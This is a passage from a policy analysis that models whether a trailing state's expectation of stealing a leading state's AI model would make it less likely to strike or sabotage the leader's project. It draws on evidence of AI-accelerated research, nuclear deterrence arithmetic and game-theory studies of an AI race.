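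Theft narrows the gap in every row, but a Rival that steals the model when d is one month is further behind than one that steals nothing when d is four months.

The best-known measure that doubles in this way is the "time horizon" from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of software task that a model completes on half its attempts, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. IFP, an American think tank, cites a doubling time of roughly seven months, but METR's data for models released in 2024 and 2025 suggest about three and a half months.

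Progress from one model to the next can be much faster than the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog analysis, estimates that the time horizon doubled almost three times in the two months between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and its Mythos Preview, from about 12 hours to 87. That would put the doubling time, d, below one month. However, the blogger converted scores on another index into hours instead of measuring the horizon directly, and a single jump between two models doesn't establish a trend.

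The capability factor also depends on how capability is measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as an exponential function of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes its equations easier to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on that index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so it is about nine million times as capable (e¹⁶) on the paper's scale. Nobody would say it is nine million times as useful to an army. The scale does not affect the paper's main result, but a capability factor means little unless an analyst specifies what the more capable model can do that the other cannot.

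Suppose that breaking into one of Rival's military networks would take an expert 80 hours. If Leader's model can handle 100-hour tasks and Rival's is behind by a factor of 2.4, Rival's can handle only 42-hour tasks, so only Leader's model could break in. If Leader's model can handle 200-hour tasks, Rival's can handle 83-hour tasks, and Rival could find the weakness itself. Leader is ahead by the same factor in both cases, but only in the first does the break-in require an ability that Rival lacks.

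### Two conditions for a decisive advantage

Katzke and Futerman give two conditions for the first state to build superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage. Its military capability would have to leap forward extremely quickly, and the new capability would have to defeat existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones.

Katzke and Futerman think a state is more likely to gain a decisive lead through a rapid leap than through many small gains, because other states could keep pace with gradual improvement. Gradual gains tend to spread across borders, and the losing states would see the result coming and could turn to espionage or force long before they lost. The leading state would also need to overcome its rivals' armies and best AI systems, even if those rivals formed a coalition.

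This condition affects both sides of the cap condition. When progress is gradual, D is long and there is plenty of time for theft to work. A very fast leap shortens D, so theft is least useful in the situation that would frighten Rival most.

Defeating nuclear deterrence is a demanding condition because a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Suppose Rival has 200 warheads that can reach Leader's cities, and Leader can destroy or intercept each one with 99 per cent reliability. If the failures are independent, the chance that no warhead gets through is

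0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, Leader would need to stop each warhead with about 99.95 per cent reliability, and it could not test the whole system before relying on it.

Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear states could probably protect their forces well enough to survive an AI-enabled first strike or cyberattack, even without leading in AI. If they are right, no lead is long enough to be decisive. They raise this doubt briefly and don't say which measures would work or how long they would take. But a state can start some protective measures now, without advanced AI, such as moving its missiles more often and cutting command networks off from outside connections.

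A state that starts preparing only after its opponent has finished the model has much less time. If Rival needs a year to protect its forces and starts on the day Leader completes the model, then in the base case it finishes three months after Leader's lead becomes decisive. Preparation also works best against known threats. Rival can plan for better submarine detection, but it cannot easily prepare for a method of attack that only Leader has discovered, using its model.

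*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a similar approach for the United States. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' fast-changing military AI, instead of counting on the first state to reach AGI gaining an overwhelming advantage. If a trailing state did the same, its rivals would need a longer lead to overpower it.

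### From a better model to military power

To turn a better AI model into a better way to track submarines or shoot down missiles, the leading state has to invent new equipment with it, then build enough of that equipment, test it, deploy it and train people to use it. A new missile defence also needs interceptors, radars and factories. A better model can improve the designs and plan the work, but it cannot by itself supply materials or remove the need for tests in the open sea.

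Cyberattacks may be an exception, because Leader can copy a finished program at almost no cost. The table divides the base case's nine months into invented steps and compares them with a cyberattack that skips the building step.

| Step | New weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Research and design | 3 months | 3 months |
| Building and deployment | 5 months | None |
| Planning and rehearsal | 1 month | 1 month |
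| Decisive lead (D) | 9 months | 4 months |

Building a new weapon and deploying it across an ocean in five months would be extraordinarily fast by today's standards, so the assumption in the first column favors Leader. The cyberattack shortens D to four months, and the cap fails even though the theft is certain.

Some 2026 evidence suggests that AI will improve fastest in software. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI research itself, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. They expect any runaway acceleration to come first in tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and progress to be slower in messier fields. Finding software flaws fits the first group fairly well because an attacker can usually test whether a program breaks in, but success at hiding a fleet of undersea sensors is harder to check.

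IFP describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a significant jump in cyber capability and warns that, in the most worrying scenarios, similar or larger jumps could come every week or even every day. The *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that automated research could bring offensive cyber capabilities sooner. Faster progress might also outpace the ability to measure them. Both sources describe possibilities, and neither claims that an AI can disable a nuclear force.

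A cyberattack would still need to meet the nuclear condition. Leader would have to reach every system that could launch a weapon, including any Rival has isolated, and keep them out of action until it had destroyed the weapons or forced Rival to give in. Code that blocked launch orders for an hour would help only if Leader could do one of these within the hour. Rival might also have backup ways to send orders that don't depend on the same computers.

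Rival may need only 500 copies of the stolen model to defend against a cyberattack, which would cut its absorption time to one month. It would then be ready in month 4, the same month Leader's cyberattack becomes decisive, so the cap would still narrowly fail. Even then, Rival would have found its own security flaws but not repaired them.

### Measures of AI speeding up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, capability doubles sooner, which reduces d, and a shorter lead may also be enough for Leader. Most of the evidence for this speedup comes from the companies that build the models, and some of it is only their employees' estimates.

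Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a shift from people writing code on laptops to agents writing and editing entire files. It reports that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. He notes that others at METR disagree and that only Claude has checked his mathematics.

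Anthropic's staff gave higher estimates, reporting a fourfold gain in productivity with Mythos Preview. By the autumn, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using its most capable internal model put the average gain at about twelvefold, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had also found that people struggle to estimate such gains accurately.

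According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI published its own figures on 18 November. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. On their own, the agents handled 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the coding for systems that run finished models.

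People still supplied most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited it with key insights.

Google has made broader claims with fewer figures. *2027*, a personal blog and a weak source, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already speeding up training and releases. The blog also reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement.

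The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

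METR took no payment, but it relied on Anthropic's data, including scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

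However, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, according to IFP. METR's estimate also falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

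Unreleased models may explain part of the difference. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's scores include three internal models better than any the public has seen. The Indian Express reports that they finished training between July and October. If a laboratory makes its fastest progress in models it does not release, Rival's analysts could study every released model and still overestimate d.

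METR's findings bear on a threshold Anthropic set for itself, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that even the July models had crossed it, though it agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

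Rodriguez notes that Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal by the time it reaches the threshold. If it does, faster research would threaten the cap both by shortening D and by lengthening the time a thief needs to get the weights.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A doubling of speed matters much more if it leads to another doubling. Cotra says a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly thinks that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Both start from METR's assessment, so they don't independently confirm each other.

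Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in people or chips. In their model, better AI makes research more productive, research makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces better AI. They estimate that 1 per cent more research effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1 per cent, and that a 15 per cent rise in efficiency adds about one point to the Epoch index. On these estimates, progress can keep accelerating only if each extra point also makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, which is enough to produce the next point.

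They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent per index point, by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. At the threshold of 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over those models may understate the gain from the latest ones.

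Later estimates by Anthropic staff show how sensitive the answer is. Reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the company's most capable internal model. At 15 per cent a point, doubling productivity takes about five points. If the two models were less than five points apart, and the staff were right, the loop would have passed the threshold. But people may overestimate their own gains, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that speeding up the tasks people do speeds up research as a whole by less, because research also depends on experiments and computing power.

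Several bottlenecks could stop the acceleration early. AI may remain poor at choosing what to study, or laboratories may run short of data or of chips for experiments. AI may also improve one part of training until the parts it cannot improve limit progress, producing a growth spurt instead of lasting acceleration. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic. Two of Cunningham's authors write in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for these limits is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

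### What faster research would do to D

Faster research shortens D by an amount that depends on how Leader would gain its advantage. Suppose Leader's advantage becomes decisive once its best model is ahead of Rival's by a fixed factor. If d is four months, a nine-month lead puts Leader ahead by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. If research speeds up, Leader reaches that factor sooner.

| Speed of progress | Doubling time (d) | Decisive lead (D) | Does the cap hold when E is 5? |
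|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4 months | 9 months | Yes |
| 1.3 times as fast | 3.1 months | 6.9 months | Yes |
| Twice as fast | 2 months | 4.5 months | No |
| 3 times as fast | 1.3 months | 3 months | No |

The three higher speeds are METR's low, central and high figures for Anthropic, applied to a hypothetical Leader. E stays at five months because faster research doesn't by itself help Rival copy a file or find more chips. On these assumptions, the cap fails at METR's central figure.

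The result changes if Leader needs new weapons. Doubling the speed of research cuts the three months of research and design to one and a half, so D falls only from 9 months to 7.5. Even instant research would leave six months of building, deployment, planning and rehearsal, and the cap would hold. For a cyberattack, doubling the speed of research cuts D from 4 months to 2.5, so Leader could act before Rival had stolen the model.

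An analyst who thinks only new weapons could defeat a nuclear force therefore has less reason to worry about faster AI research than one who thinks software might be enough. An analyst who is unsure can give each possibility a probability, such as 60 per cent that no lead would be decisive, 25 per cent that D is nine months, 10 per cent that it is four months and 5 per cent that it is two months. Leader's 12-month lead without theft would then have a 40 per cent chance of being decisive. Theft would shorten the lead to five months and cut that chance to 15 per cent.

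Theft rules out a decisive lead only in the nine-month case. If new evidence of faster research led the analyst to move 15 percentage points of probability from the nine-month case to the four-month case, the chance of a decisive lead would rise to 30 per cent with theft and stay at 40 per cent without it. If Rival instead isolated its command networks well enough to make both short cases impossible, theft would reduce the chance to zero.

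## Whether a trailing state would steal or strike

Theft can make a decisive lead less likely, but even a modest remaining chance of domination might frighten Rival enough to attack. Rival's decision also depends on what it would lose by attacking, how well the attack would work, and what it expects Leader to do with an advantage.

### The RAND study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine whether the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could lead to war. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They ask how rapid progress towards it would affect relations between states, without trying to predict whether anyone will build it. RAND published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced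 AI*.

Their framework has four variables:

- The expected shift in the balance of power, including its size, its speed and how long it would last.
- How well different kinds of preventive action would work.
- What each kind of action would cost.
- How inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

According to passages quoted in Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, Burdette and Demelash think a preventive attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift in power to leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival and believes that using force to prevent this is worthwhile. The risk of an attack over AGI is greatest if leaders expect rapid change, explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and think the first state to build AGI will keep its advantage for a long time. Import AI notes that thoroughly briefing officials on how powerful AI may become could therefore make an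 attack more likely.

Burdette and Demelash then examine three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This may be because a state with a monopoly could use its AI in the attack, while a trailing state would have to fight a stronger opponent over an advantage that nobody has yet seen.

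Both findings limit how much expected theft could reduce the risk of war. That risk is already low, and the argument about theft mainly concerns a trailing state that wants to prevent a monopoly, which is the less likely attacker of the two. However, the low probability is for war. Covert sabotage could be much more common, because a state can often carry it out without starting a war.

### Rival's choice in numbers

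Suppose Rival counts being dominated by Leader as a loss of 100. A strike on Leader's project brings Rival a loss of 20, including retaliation and the risk of a wider war, and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it removes the danger of a decisive lead; otherwise the danger is unchanged.

Let q be the chance, in Rival's judgement, that Leader will gain a decisive lead if Rival doesn't strike. Rival's expected loss from waiting is 100q. If it strikes, it pays 20 for certain and still faces half the danger, so its expected loss is 20 + 50q. Striking is better when

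100q > 20 + 50q, which means q > 0.4

Rival therefore strikes if it puts the chance of a decisive lead above 40 per cent.

Without theft, Rival puts that chance at 0.6. It is more worried than the analyst in the earlier example, who gave a 12-month lead a 40 per cent chance of being decisive. After a successful theft, Rival puts the chance at 0.1, since Leader might still manage to use a five-month lead. If t is the probability that the theft succeeds, then

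q = 0.6 × (1 − t) + 0.1 × t = 0.6 − 0.5t

This falls to 0.4 when t is 0.4, so expected theft removes the motive for a strike only if Rival thinks the theft has more than a 40 per cent chance of success. If Rival thinks it has no chance of stealing the model, it loses 60 by waiting and 50 by striking, so it strikes. If it thinks the chance is 80 per cent, it loses 20 by waiting and 30 by striking, so it waits.

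Theft succeeds here only if Rival can use the model as well as copy it. Suppose Rival has a 70 per cent chance of getting the weights in time and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of freeing enough chips to use them. The chance that both happen is 35 per cent, which makes q 0.425. Rival would still strike, even though its spies would probably get the weights in time.

The calculation also uses Rival's beliefs, which may be wrong. If its spies have an 80 per cent chance of success but its leaders believe the chance is only 30 per cent, the leaders will put q at 0.45 and order a strike they don't need. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller likewise argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can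 actually do.

Another contributor, James Fearon, thinks AI is very unlikely to let any state disarm a nuclear power. A nuclear state could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, isolate its command systems or find other ways to deliver its warheads, and an attacker could never rehearse the full attack. If Rival's leaders accepted his reasoning, they would put q close to zero and have no reason to strike, with or without theft. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cautions that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. It also notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may judge the same balance of power very differently.

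### Which variables expected theft changes

Each of RAND's four variables corresponds to a number in the example.

| Variable | In the example | Effect of expected theft |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | A 0.6 chance of a decisive lead | Lowers it to 0.1 if theft is certain |
| How well preventive action works | A strike works half the time | Little effect on a strike, but may make sabotage easier |
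| What it costs | 20 for a strike | Raises it if an attack would cost Rival its spies' access |
| How inevitable conflict seems | A loss of 100, which assumes Leader would use its advantage | Little effect, or a harmful one if Leader discovers the theft |

Theft mainly changes the expected shift in power. The effect can be large because theft makes the leading state's advantage less durable, and Burdette and Demelash count the belief that an advantage will last among those that make an attack most likely. In the case for MAIM that Delaney examines, China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has similarly advanced capabilities. If China stole a copy that it could use at scale, the second condition would no longer hold.

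The other variables determine whether a lower expected shift in power changes Rival's decision. If the strike still works half the time, it is worthwhile only when q exceeds the strike's cost divided by 50. A strike that costs more than 30 is not worthwhile even without theft, because q would have to exceed 0.6. A strike that costs less than 5 is worthwhile even if theft is certain, because a 0.1 chance of a decisive lead remains. Expected theft can change Rival's decision only if the strike costs between 5 and 30.

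The expected loss from striking a nuclear-armed state could easily be greater than that. If Rival counts a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, a 3 per cent chance of starting one already adds 30 to the expected loss from a strike. Any further loss would make Rival hold back, even if it had no hope of stealing the model. This fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that war is unlikely, and suggests that expected theft matters most for limited attacks, which a state might think it could carry out without starting a nuclear war.

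*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), which models preventive trade wars, has a similar pattern. A declining power must decide whether to fight a rising one before the balance of power shifts. War is more likely when the shift is larger or fighting costs less. Nothing can prevent war if the cost is low enough, and the declining power has no reason to attack if it is high enough. At costs in between, the rising power can keep the peace by buying off the declining one. A stolen model might have the same effect as such a payment, though Leader would not have agreed to it.

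Mueller describes three ways a leading state might avert an attack, and each changes a different number in the calculation. Leader could protect its project, which makes a strike less likely to work. If a strike worked only a quarter of the time, Rival would need to put q above 0.8 before it struck. Leader could also threaten retaliation, which increases the harm Rival expects from striking. Or it could offer Rival something, such as openness about its project or an agreement to share technology. Expected theft resembles such an agreement because it gives Rival a reason to prefer peace, but Rival can't hold Leader to it.

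Rival's fear that conflict is inevitable also matters, and theft does little to reduce it. If Rival thought there was only an even chance that Leader would use a decisive advantage against it, its expected loss would fall from 100 to 50. Rival would then strike only if q were above 0.8, so it would wait even if theft were impossible. If Leader discovered the theft, it might become more hostile, which could convince Rival that conflict was unavoidable.

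An attack can also end Rival's chance to steal. Suppose Leader responds to a failed strike by expelling Rival's agents and sealing its own laboratory. Rival then faces the full 0.6 chance of a decisive lead whenever the strike fails, so its expected loss from striking is 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50, however good its spies were beforehand. Its expected loss from waiting is 60 − 50t, so Rival waits if the probability of theft is above 0.2, half the level needed before.

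### Waiting to see whether the theft works

So far, Rival has had to choose once, before it knows whether it will get the weights. In the base case, it could instead wait until month 3, find out whether the theft has worked, and still have six months before Leader's lead becomes decisive.

If a strike in month 3 would work as well as one today, Rival should wait. Suppose t is 0.2. If Rival strikes now, its expected loss is 45. If it waits and strikes only if the theft fails, it has a 20 per cent chance of losing 10 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 50, which averages 42. Expected theft delays the strike, but it is too unlikely to remove the motive. During those three months Rival might learn that Leader is further from a decisive advantage than it thought, or the two governments might reach an agreement.

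A late strike, made after the model is finished, would probably work less well. Training a leading model takes many chips, so destroying one large site could delay it for months. Once the model is finished, Leader can keep copies in several places and run them wherever it has enough chips. If a late strike worked only a quarter of the time, Rival would expect to lose 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 65 by striking late and 60 by doing nothing. Rival would therefore not strike late, so its average loss would be 50 from waiting and 45 from striking now.

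In that situation, Rival has until Leader finishes the model to act. The hope of stealing the model delays a strike only if Rival thinks it could still strike after a failed theft. Rival may also misjudge how much time it has, because developers can finish models without announcing them. In her contribution to Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are deeply uncertain about one another's capabilities and intentions. If Rival suspected but did not know that Leader was nearly finished, it would be under pressure to strike early.

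### Theft instead of sabotage, or in preparation for it

Sabotage usually brings the attacker smaller losses than a strike. Mueller points out that victims of covert attacks may struggle to work out who was responsible, which makes retaliation a weaker deterrent. If Rival loses 3 by attempting sabotage and the attempt works one time in five, its expected loss is 3 + 80q. The table compares the three options as theft becomes more likely.

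| Chance of successful theft (t) | Chance of a decisive lead (q) | Loss if Rival waits | Loss if it sabotages | Loss if it strikes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 60 | 51 | 50 | Strike |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50 | 43 | 45 | Sabotage |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 | 35 | 40 | Sabotage |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 19 | 30 | Sabotage |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 11 | 25 | Wait |

A 20 per cent chance of theft is enough to make Rival prefer sabotage to a strike, but Rival gives up sabotage only if theft is more than 90 per cent likely. On these numbers, expected theft does more to prevent open attacks than covert ones, and Leader's data centres could still be sabotaged.

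The analysis so far has assumed that Rival's chance of successful sabotage does not depend on whether it can steal the model. In practice, the same access may allow both. A hacker who reaches the servers holding the weights may also be able to alter the weights, and an agent who learns how a laboratory moves its files may learn which machines the laboratory cannot do without. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes the American supply chain for AI infrastructure as highly exposed to both espionage and denial operations, which prevent an opponent from using its own equipment. It notes that American data centres depend on Chinese manufacturers for key components, and that many of these components could be compromised.

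Suppose the spies' access doubles the chance that sabotage works, from one in five to two in five. Rival's expected loss from sabotage falls to 3 + 60q. Even if theft is certain and q is only 0.1, Rival's expected loss is 9 if it sabotages the project and 10 if it waits. Rival steals the model and then sabotages the project, so theft has not replaced sabotage.

Theft and sabotage can still interfere with each other. If Rival corrupts Leader's training run, it will have only a corrupted model to steal. It could avoid this by stealing the finished model first and then damaging the data centres, which would leave Leader with its weights but fewer chips to run them on. Theft and sabotage also often need different access. A spy who can read a file may not be able to change it, and neither permission lets the spy shut down the cooling system.

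Sabotage may also reveal that Rival has spies in the laboratory. Suppose they can steal Leader's next model too if Leader doesn't discover them. Losing that access would raise Leader's chance of a decisive lead on the next model from 0.1 to 0.6, adding 50 to Rival's expected loss. The sabotage in the example gains Rival only 1, so it would not be worthwhile if the risk of exposure were above 2 per cent. A Rival with lasting access therefore has a good reason to leave Leader's project alone. If it expected to lose its spies soon anyway, it would lose little by exposing them, and it might use their access for sabotage while it could.

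Leader therefore can't tell from a theft alone whether Rival is content to keep pace or has agents in place for a later attack. Leader may also not know about the intrusion. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation unaware that a cyberattack had already compromised it, and so overestimate its chances.

### What games and models show

No state has faced this choice over an advanced AI project, so some researchers use games to study it. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers said this concern had been growing. Teams competed for researchers, computing power and data, and disruptions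 to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it.

This is some evidence that people who imagine themselves losing such a race will consider force. It is weak evidence about how often a real government would, because players don't risk their own cities and know the game ends after a few hours. The reported result also combines all governments that thought they were falling behind, so it does not show whether those that expected to copy the leader's AI attacked less often.

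In RAND's exercises on the arrival of AGI, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants recommended how the US government should respond to a scenario called Two Moonshots. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Participants who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that belief in a first-mover advantage makes attack more likely. It also suggests that Rival's leaders may not compare their options carefully if they think time is running out.

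Game theory is more exact, but its results depend heavily on its assumptions. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins by modeling the United States and China as players in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. He finds that a growing shared danger, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

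Theft is not among the moves or complications Root adds. A simple version of the game shows how theft might matter. Suppose each country scores 3 if neither sabotages the other. If only one does, it scores 4 and its victim scores 0. If both do, each scores 1. Sabotage adds one point to a country's score whatever the other country does.

Now suppose each country can also steal the other's model, and that this adds 2 points whether or not it commits sabotage. Both countries will steal and sabotage, because sabotage still adds 1 point. Theft discourages sabotage only if a country with a stolen model gains less from sabotage than a country without one. If the gain falls from 1 point to a quarter of a point, a small chance of being caught could be enough to deter sabotage. Root's result therefore counts against the argument about theft only if a stolen model would leave the gain from sabotage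 largely unchanged.

Root's cooperative outcome involves keeping dangerous AI from spreading. This is in tension with the argument about theft, because measures that kept weights away from terrorists would probably also make them harder for Rival to steal. Leader and Rival might cooperate more to prevent the spread of dangerous AI while Rival grew more worried about falling behind.

None of these findings compares states that expect to steal with states that don't. Researchers could test whether that expectation matters by running the same game with two sets of groups. In the first, the trailing team would know it can probably copy the leader's model, and in the second it would know it can't. If trailing teams in the first set attacked less often, that would support the argument that expected theft makes preventive strikes less likely. Researchers would have to count sabotage separately from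 military strikes, because theft might reduce one and increase the other.

### Proposals and attacks

Some American analysts have proposed that their government prepare for such an attack. *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, which the think tank CNAS published in August 2026, recommends that officials use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how Washington might block a Chinese AGI project. Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, thinks the government should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before China has finished it. Officials would have to decide which facilities to attack and with which weapons, and judge whether the attack might lead to general war.

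The United States was ahead of China when Stokes made the proposal, but he was planning for a surprise Chinese breakthrough, which would put the United States in Rival's position. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear-armed powers. The proposal shows that a mainstream analyst is willing to consider a preventive strike over AI, but not that the US government has adopted such a plan or that Chinese officials are considering one.

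Stokes does not assume that AGI guarantees domination. CNAS argues that a country would first have to convert its AI into wealth, power and influence, which may not always be possible. A state might therefore plan for a strike even if it thought a decisive lead was far from certain. In the example, Rival only needs to believe that the chance of such a lead is above 40 per cent.

Stokes also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. He presents force mainly as a way to prevent AGI and theft as a way to respond to it, so his plan does not treat theft as a complete substitute for a strike. But officials may not know whether they are still trying to prevent AGI or already responding to it, because, as CNAS notes, AGI may not arrive at a single observable moment.

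Stokes says that for decades the US government has not organised its spies to collect technological secrets. If he is right, American officials might be less confident that theft would succeed if the US were trailing than Chinese officials would be if China were. If the Americans put the chance of success at 0.3 and otherwise shared Rival's estimates, they would put q at 0.45 and prefer an immediate strike to doing nothing. A government that put the chance at 0.7 would put q at 0.25 and hold back.

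In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks show that a state can reach such buildings and may think them worth attacking. They are weak evidence about whether Rival would start a war over AI, because Iran was already in a conflict, had no nuclear weapons, and hit commercial sites outside the United States. An attack on Leader's main AI project would be a direct attack on a nuclear power.

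## What a leader does when it expects its lead to be stolen

Rival may hold back from a strike because it expects to steal Leader's model, but Leader can foresee the theft too. One prediction is that Leader will try less hard to win a lead it can't keep. The opposite prediction is that Leader will use its lead while it lasts, by speeding up research, cutting safety work, threatening Rival, or attacking Rival to preserve a monopoly. If the second prediction is right, expected theft could make Rival less likely to strike and still make a war or an accident more likely.

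### Why expected theft might slow a race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risks, without knowing the other's choice. One country builds AGI first and receives the first-mover payoff, while the other receives a second-mover payoff from adopting the technology later. The countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the risks they see in going faster. If the risks look larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

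Theft is not a move in this game, but it would probably raise the second mover's payoff. Suppose the first mover receives 100 and the second 20, and accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24, so a country that counts the extra risk as a loss of 15 will accelerate. If theft raises the second mover's payoff to 60, the gain falls to 12, so the country keeps to the baseline.

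The example assumes that the first mover's payoff doesn't depend on what it does before the thief catches up. A real leader might gain more by acting quickly, in which case expected theft would give it a reason to hurry.

### Jordan's puzzle

If expected theft slowed races, it should have discouraged investors, but Jordan noticed that OpenAI raised $40 billion even though states could probably steal its models. Jordan was equally puzzled that people pay to develop open models.

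One explanation is that a company can earn its money back before a thief catches up. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $250 million a month after running costs. It pays for itself in four months, which in the base case is a month before Rival can use a stolen copy. Even once Rival can use the copy, the company loses no customers to an intelligence service that keeps the model secret.

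AGI may also be valuable enough to be worth pursuing even if it is stolen. If it were worth $10 trillion to its developer and theft destroyed 95 per cent of that value, $500 billion would remain. A one-in-ten chance of earning that would be worth $50 billion, more than the whole funding round.

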